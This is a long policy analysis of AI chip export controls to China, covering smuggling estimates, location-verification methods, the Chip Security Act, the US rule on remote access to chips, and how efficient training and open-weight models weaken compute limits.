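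Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. These sales can't explain the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, which would have sold for only $4,000 each. Nvidia may have sold many of the stockpiled chips in another quarter or to intermediaries outside China, or the count, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

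On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). She gave no reason. The day before, the US government had issued new rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese customers. But China had already refused most deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

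The potential sales were large. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, 600,000 of them would equal about 4% of the world's stock at the start of 2026. Neither the American decision to sell them nor the Chinese decision to hold them back is strong evidence of whether controlling the makers can work. Both governments could regulate the trade because it passed through one seller and a few large buyers.

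### Control that depends on allies

No single government controls the supply chain. The United States has most of the designers, but it needs Taiwan for manufacturing, South Korea for much of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking machines. As with CoCom, a restriction can fail if one participating country keeps selling. But the United States can claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days, with a possible extension of 90 days, to adopt similar restrictions. If they did not, and further delay would harm American national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself.

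The allies don't share the costs equally. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, according to IO+, and critics in the Netherlands point out that Washington let Nvidia sell chips to China while pressing ASML to stop selling machines. During a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was working to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The bill's sponsors still expected to attach it to the annual defence bill. China has added to the pressure with decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

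Controls also give the excluded state a reason to build its own industry. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chipmakers. Revenue at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC grew 20% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but the combined market share of China's three largest contract manufacturers was 8.5%, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). This is a share of revenue, so it can fall when TSMC sells more expensive AI chips, even if Chinese factories produce more.

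People disagree about whether tighter limits would speed up this effort. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that they would make China develop competing machines sooner. John Moolenaar, the congressman who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry, then drive ASML out of the market. The H200 episode partly supports Moolenaar, because Beijing kept favouring Chinese chips even after Washington had agreed to let China buy better ones. Nvidia, however, says three years of excessive controls strengthened its foreign competitors. Nobody can observe how hard China would have worked on its own chips without the controls.

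## AI chips after sale: counting, smuggling and location checks

Once a chip leaves the factory, supplier states depend on its buyers to keep it where they said it would go, and there are many chips to track. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running, assuming chips go into service three months after sale.

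### How quickly new chips outnumber the old

The stock is still growing fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in computing power at 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian report on the same data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. At this pace, the 20 million would have grown to about 32 million by the middle of 2026.

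In the turnover formula, growth of 2.6-fold gives g = ln 2.6, or about 0.96. If every chip sold from now on had a safeguard, such as a location check, and owners retired chips at r = 0.2, chips without the safeguard would supply 31% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 10% after two.

Those shares fall even faster for inference, which means running a finished model. Li's headline figure of 4.6-fold measures capacity for AI agents, which depends on a chip's memory and connections as well as its speed. By that measure, old chips would have 18% of the capacity after a year and 3% after two. But the index is calculated from hardware specifications, and when Epoch AI tested one recent Nvidia chip on a real model, the chip reached about half the predicted throughput.

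Most of the old chips would still be there after two years, with more than 20 million H100-equivalents in use. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million of them could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A safeguard on new chips alone would therefore not stop anyone from repeating what was possible in 2023.

### What an inspector could count

The computer makers interviewed for the 1995 export study thought tracking became difficult at between about 200 and several thousand machines. Whether AI chips are few enough to track by that standard depends on the unit of control. The table divides the 20 million H100-equivalents by the size of each unit to find the largest number of those units that could exist. It uses 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

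| Unit of control | H100-equivalents in each | Largest possible number | Against the 1995 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 1 | 20 million | Fails |
| Server | 8 | 2.5 million | Fails |
| Cluster drawing 0.85 megawatts | 760 | 26,000 | Fails |
| Data centre drawing 10 megawatts | 9,000 | 2,200 | Doubtful |
| Data centre drawing 100 megawatts | 90,000 | 220 | Passes |

The true number of physical chips is lower, but the difference is far too small to matter. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI. The last row is less reliable than it looks, because the limit referred to one manufacturer's customers and because the stock of chips is growing. By mid-2026 there could have been at most about 360 sites of 100 megawatts.

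Concentrated ownership makes AI chips easier to monitor. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's calculations from chip purchase records. Over 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). If the rest were all in 100-megawatt data centres, there would be fewer than 70 to monitor abroad.

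Large data centres are also hard to hide. One that draws 100 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes, so it needs a high-voltage connection and a substation, and the power company knows it is there. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the chillers, fans or cooling towers that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Construction takes many months, which gives analysts several chances to spot a site, and thermal images can suggest whether it is running. Outsiders can estimate the size of even a Chinese centre. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

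A photograph can't show whose programs the chips are running, and an ordinary cloud data centre looks much like one built for AI. A photograph also wouldn't reveal the 0.85-megawatt cluster in the table, which uses no more power than many hospitals and could fit inside an existing building. Electricity records are more useful in these cases, especially when compared with import records. A site that had imported 10,000 H100s but drew only 2 megawatts could be running at most about 1,800 of them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

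Counting chips at data centres has already revealed one large discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia surveyed Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Bloomberg reported these figures, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

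A single AI chip is much harder to spot than a large data centre. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington describes smugglers relabelling shipments as tea or toys. AI chips therefore rate low on detectability when officials look for them individually, and high when they are in a large data centre.

### Smuggling by the server

The largest known case involves servers rather than loose chips. American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro, including an executive, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia equipment. They allege that the servers went to a front company and that brokers then sent most of them to China. The front company had nowhere to store or use so many machines. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion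 represents about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

This was possible because Nvidia often does not deal directly with the user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert it. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American police can do less, and selling them is legal in China. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers claimed a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers the data unreliable.

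Smaller quantities are easier to document. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The group also identified 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These are minimum figures, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. A military laboratory that needs a few dozen chips can evidently get them, even if larger-scale smuggling becomes difficult.

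### Estimating the total

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate, by Epoch AI, starts from the export side, using indictments and press reports that allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%.

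A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's typical discount for reporting errors leaves 80% of those, or about 153,000. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the total. Epoch AI also says the alleged 300,000 or so equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources.

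| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Smuggled share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 56% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 34% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 14% |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this method gives a median of 530,000. The other method starts with sellers inside China. It multiplies their number, somewhere between 20 and 200 in 2025, by how many chips each sold, then adds an allowance for chips that never passed through a dealer. Its median is 700,000.

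Several other estimates overlap with these, so they are not independent confirmation. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from that work, and an analyst at ChinaTalk extended it to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. This is probably Epoch AI's estimate, since its 660,000 H100-equivalents correspond to 466,000 physical chips.

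Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the Supermicro case's price per unit of computing power, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. Still, a gap this large for one country makes a total near the bottom of Epoch AI's range look less likely.

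The central estimate means that about a third of the AI computing power in China had been smuggled there, with a range of about 19% to 57%. Nvidia has called the diversion insignificant and a drop in the ocean compared with what China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The diversion is small as a share of the world's chips, about 3%, but even the low estimate is about a fifth of China's own computing power, which is much harder to call insignificant.

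These shares may understate what China gained. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, an H100-equivalent measures only peak speed, not memory or software. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is especially good at running AI agents.

The export limits still kept China well behind. Its legal, domestic and smuggled chips together came to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the 20 million that makers had sold worldwide. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the limits, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the limits.

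### Where a chip can't be

In 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Site visits are an older way to check on chips after delivery, and smugglers have learned to deceive inspectors. Allen, an analyst who testified to Congress, cited an investigation by The Information that found smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before a visit. Nvidia inspects some very large orders itself, but Epoch AI lists one such order, for 2,400 chips, as smuggled.

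Location verification would let officials question the chip directly. In the version that most researchers favour, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside its circuits and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

**distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

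If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 12 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is at most 1,800 km away, because the signal can't travel faster than light (300,000 km/s × 0.012 s ÷ 2 = 1,800 km). Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the mainland. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, so the chip is probably within 1,200 km.

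Delays can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer, so an owner could fake a nearby location only by extracting the secret key and putting it in a machine close to the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since a congested network may be the cause. Servers also need to be close to chips that are near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply in less than a millisecond to show that it was still in Vietnam.

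Satellite positioning is more precise than timing checks, but its signals are too weak to reach most chips indoors, and a transmitter can imitate them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that timing checks could work through software alone and would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is less than the US price of two of Nvidia's eight-chip B300 servers. A software-only check could also work on chips that customers already have, if they install the update.

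The method cannot locate a chip that is switched off or cut off from the internet, because the chip sends no reply. It may be in a smuggler's crate, a warehouse or a bank's isolated network. A missing reply therefore only gives officials a reason to investigate, and they need a rule that obliges the owner to explain it by a deadline. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, proposes that auditors visit data centres that stay offline.

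In a CSET report, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared timing checks with other methods. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, sending chips in by mail, inventory software and satellite positioning were not secure enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. But Feldgoise said the timing method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

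A B300 server sells for about $450,000 more in China than in the United States. Under the deterrence formula, the penalty must exceed $1.8 million per server to deter a smuggler who has a 25% chance of getting caught, ignoring his costs. Location checks that doubled this chance would halve the necessary penalty to $900,000. They would not remove the profit, because they only report where a chip is, whereas North Korea's phone software deletes forbidden films.

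### From voluntary software to the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the bill would require restricted chips to have security mechanisms before export, such as periodic check-ins with a server, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the draft would let companies choose among facility inspections, their own attestations and timing signals.

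By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent it needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The version Eastland describes would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on chips sent abroad. Companies could therefore choose inventory software, which CSET considers insecure.

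Nvidia opposed such measures in 2025, citing the Clipper chip and saying that its products should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The comparison is weak for this bill because the Clipper chip gave the government a way into customers' private calls, while a location check reveals which country a chip is in and doesn't affect how it works, much like the tracing dots printed by colour copiers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage saying that the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nvidia's objection applies better to a proposal that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, plans to introduce in 2027. It would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before going online, so someone would have the power to keep them offline.

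In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection has since weakened. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment. It already had a tool called Fleet Intelligence that reports which chips a customer has and where they are. On 30 November it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool and would check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 processors, so nobody has yet tried it on the millions that a law would cover.

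Nvidia thus has moderate control over its chips after sale. It supplies their drivers and updates and can refuse further orders, but a chip keeps working without Nvidia's help. Tighter control might drive away customers. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including location tracking. Buyers elsewhere may also dislike a device that sends information to a foreign government.

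Another objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it, is harder to answer. Tech Policy Press points out that a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Renting the chips instead

Many Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips because they could rent time on them abroad. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, barred sales of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not say whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented time on chips in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026). *A Changing Export Control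 Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes remote access as the easier route for restricted firms. Such access, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude, lets Chinese companies use more computing power than the 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside the country provide.

According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or the other countries under an American arms embargo.

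The rule measures that amount in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. The threshold is 12 million:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s**

TechCrunch's figure, which The Vanguard USA repeats, is about 750. A data centre using newer chips would reach the threshold with roughly 300 of Nvidia's B200s, or fewer than 40 servers. The rule therefore easily covers the training of leading models. But companies can still rent a few hundred chips without a licence, which is enough to run models for many customers or to train small ones.

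TPP resembles the Mtops of the 1990s, but BIS has corrected a fault in the old limit, which buyers could avoid by linking several small computers that were each below it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres, whether the link is physical or digital. A Chinese company could still rent several hundred chips from each of twenty unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but adequate for answering users' questions.

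The rule also covers chips already in use. A foreign data centre needs a licence if it later starts selling more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American officials can't easily remove chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but they can stop its owner from buying more. In such a fast-growing market, an operator stuck with its current chips would soon fall behind competitors.

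Enforcement falls largely on the companies. A chip seller must ask each data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the forbidden use. The data centre is best placed to catch and stop misuse, because it keeps the chips, sees who pays and can cut a customer off at once. It has far more control over a chip it rents out than Nvidia has over one it has sold. But it earns money from those customers, who may use shell companies, and it may struggle to tell what their programs do. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, but the same chips can train other kinds of model.

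BIS added two measures closer to the makers. The first requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates. The first five countries have an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements, and the UAE has one for certain approved entities. The second requires chip manufacturers and packaging companies to get a licence before they hand over certain advanced chips, unless the designer is on an approved list or qualifies as authorised. Only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries can qualify, so Israeli designers need individual approval. The second measure makes it harder to repeat what Huawei reportedly did through Sophgo, because TSMC can no longer assume an unfamiliar designer is harmless until something looks suspicious.

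The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also asked Congress for a law to extend its authority. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would settle the question by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing power. Nvidia said in July that the proposal could materially affect its business, but by the end of November it supported such legislation.

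If the rule works, it may also make smuggling more attractive. Chinese firms that could rent chips lawfully had little reason to buy smuggled ones at twice the price. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of other Nvidia chips in China within about three months. A data centre that rents to a Chinese company at least keeps records and can end the contract, but there is no such control over a smuggled server.

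## What can replace controlled chips, and how soon

A company that can't buy, rent or smuggle restricted chips may still get the AI it wants. It can use chips made in China, train a model with less computing, or download one that someone else trained. All four of the earlier restrictions on technology with an easy and popular substitute failed, so the availability of substitutes may matter more for AI chips than any other feature. It needs three separate scores, because a substitute that is good enough for running a model may be useless for training one.

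| Use of the chips | Computing needed | Main substitutes | Substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Thousands of chips for a year | Chinese-made chips, mainly for Chinese developers | Low, but medium for China |
| Adapting a published model | From one chip to a few dozen | Almost any AI chip, or gaming cards for small models | High |
| Running a published model | A few chips per copy | The same | High for one copy, low for millions of users |

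The last two rows concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (weights) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Adapting such a model means training it a little further, for example to improve it at one task or remove its safety features.

### Chips made in China

Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, but training never keeps it fully busy. If it averages 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes:

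**10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 8,000 H100-years**

That means 8,000 chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5 a little below this size, at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok 4 well above it, at 5 × 10^26. It labels both figures speculative.

China could manage such a run without smuggling. The chips it had bought legally or made itself came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 8,000 is less than 1% of that. How far China could go with only its own chips is less clear. Huawei has depended on TSMC for many of its dies and on foreign firms for high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese factories can't yet replace either cheaply. Even a Chinese chip with the same peak speed as an American one may train models more slowly if its memory or software is worse.

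Chinese-made chips are a partial substitute for controlled chips. They help China train some large models, but Chinese developers must split less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power between training, research and serving customers.

These chips also help only against rules that China has not accepted. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Their limits on computing power would apply regardless of who made the chip, and they list Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 among the systems covered.

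### Training with less computing

Better methods and data reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, but nobody knows exactly how fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a 2- to 6-fold reduction each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a reduction of 16- to 60-fold a year and contrasts this with a widely used estimate of about 3-fold by Ho and colleagues.

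The last two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. MIRI's figure covers models released between 2023 and 2025 and includes later stages of training. It is based on the most efficient models at each level of ability, so it describes how little computing power a follower needs to catch up.

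Estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given level of performance falls depend heavily on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and used about an eighth of the computing. At that rate, the computing needed would fall nearly 4,000-fold in a year. More likely, the two companies' methods and data already differed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made several such comparisons and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives 10-fold as its author's best guess, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

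Some of the gains help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more computing in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern transformer needed about 6 times less computing than an older design in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. Someone with a small cluster would therefore benefit less from such changes than the yearly averages imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the paper's results for large models are extrapolations.

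Better data, including data generated by other models, may explain much of the rest. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and used about 3% of the computing. Distillation works only if a stronger model already exists, so it helps followers more than leaders.

The effect on chip controls is easiest to see with a fixed target. Suppose that the computing needed to match today's 10^26-operation model falls by a constant factor, a, each year. After t years a developer needs:

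**8,000 ÷ a^t H100-years**

The last column of the table uses 16 H100s because that is the largest cluster Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly reduction | H100-years needed after three years | Years until 1,000 H100s could do it in a year | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1,000 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 300 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 37 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
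| 10-fold | 8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Scher and colleagues think that states could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By these estimates, today's 10^26-operation run is at or near the size that inspectors can find. After three years at the 3-fold rate, a developer could match it with 300 chips running for a year, which inspectors might miss. Finishing in three months would take 1,200 chips. At the 6-fold rate, the developer would need 37 chips running for a year, or about five servers.

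The American rule on rented computing has a threshold of about 758 H100s. A year-long run of this kind would fall below it after a little over two years at the 3-fold rate, or about 16 months at the 6-fold rate.

The bottom row is the least believable because it depends on a rate measured over about two years continuing, and much of that rate may come from copying stronger models. Even so, the gap between 3-fold and 10-fold is large enough to change a regulator's plans, because a 16-chip limit would last nearly six years at the slower rate but less than three at the faster one.

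Meanwhile, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues for three years, a leading run will grow from 10^26 operations to about 1.25 × 10^28, or roughly a million H100-years. Only a few companies and states could then train a leading model, and they would need enormous data centres. This trend may weaken, since Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing. But while it holds, officials can still monitor leading developers through their chips, even as older capabilities spread to people they can't monitor.

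### Gaming cards and scattered computers

Consumer graphics cards are a poor substitute for controlled chips in training large models. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, while a gaming card has at most a few tens of gigabytes of memory. A developer would have to link dozens of cards just to store one model, and many more to train it. Slow connections between machines would waste much of the cards' speed, as they did in the commodity clusters of the 1990s.

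Some developers are trying to remove that obstacle by spreading training across computers in several places and having them exchange data less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, by comparison, has about a trillion. Nobody knows whether scattered training can keep up with the leaders, but the paper warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if the method keeps improving.

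Gaming cards are much better at running small models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She gives no measurements, and the time must vary with the task. If she is roughly right, a rule on AI chips can keep any given ability from ordinary computer owners for only a few years.

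### Models that anyone can download

A published model shortens that wait, because its users don't have to train anything. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier edition of the report put the lag at three months. The gap on Epoch's capability index was about 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

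The lag depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that public tests may understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A lag of four months on public tests could therefore be closer to eight. Either way, the lag is much shorter than the years a small developer would need to repeat a leading training run.

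A company can train a strong open model without a vast number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 460 years to do that, compared with about 5,300 years for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. Such estimates usually leave out experiments and failed attempts, so Moonshot must have had more computing power than this. But export limits that still allow a company a few thousand chips don't prevent it from training a strong model and giving it away.

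Once a model's weights are public, chip limits do little to stop people from adapting it. For example, removing Llama 2's safety features cost $200. The MIRI draft would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 operations, but 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days under the draft's assumptions.

Running a large model takes more memory than adapting a small one, but far fewer chips than training. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the largest open models. A criminal group may need to run only one copy, but a company with millions of customers, or an army that wants AI agents working day and night, needs many more chips. Export limits can therefore restrict how much AI a country uses even after they no longer restrict which models it has.

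The lag also results partly from developers' choices. Leading American companies keep most of their best models private, while several Chinese companies publish theirs. Companies that publish their models could stop releasing new ones at any time, but they couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Should states control smaller clusters?

One response is to lower the limits as training becomes more efficient. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would set the permitted amount of computing and could reduce it as algorithms improve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before.

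The MIRI draft sets low limits from the start, banning training above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and requiring approval for anything above 10^22. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because few individuals own that many and because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

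This search would be enormous, because the chips sold by the end of 2025 could fill up to 1.25 million clusters of 16. Even if inspectors set aside the 71% of chips that belong to five American companies, up to 360,000 clusters would remain, whereas computer makers in the 1990s expected trouble with a few thousand machines. The actual number of small clusters is much lower, since most chips are in large data centres, but nobody knows what it is. Scher and colleagues still want to look for them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

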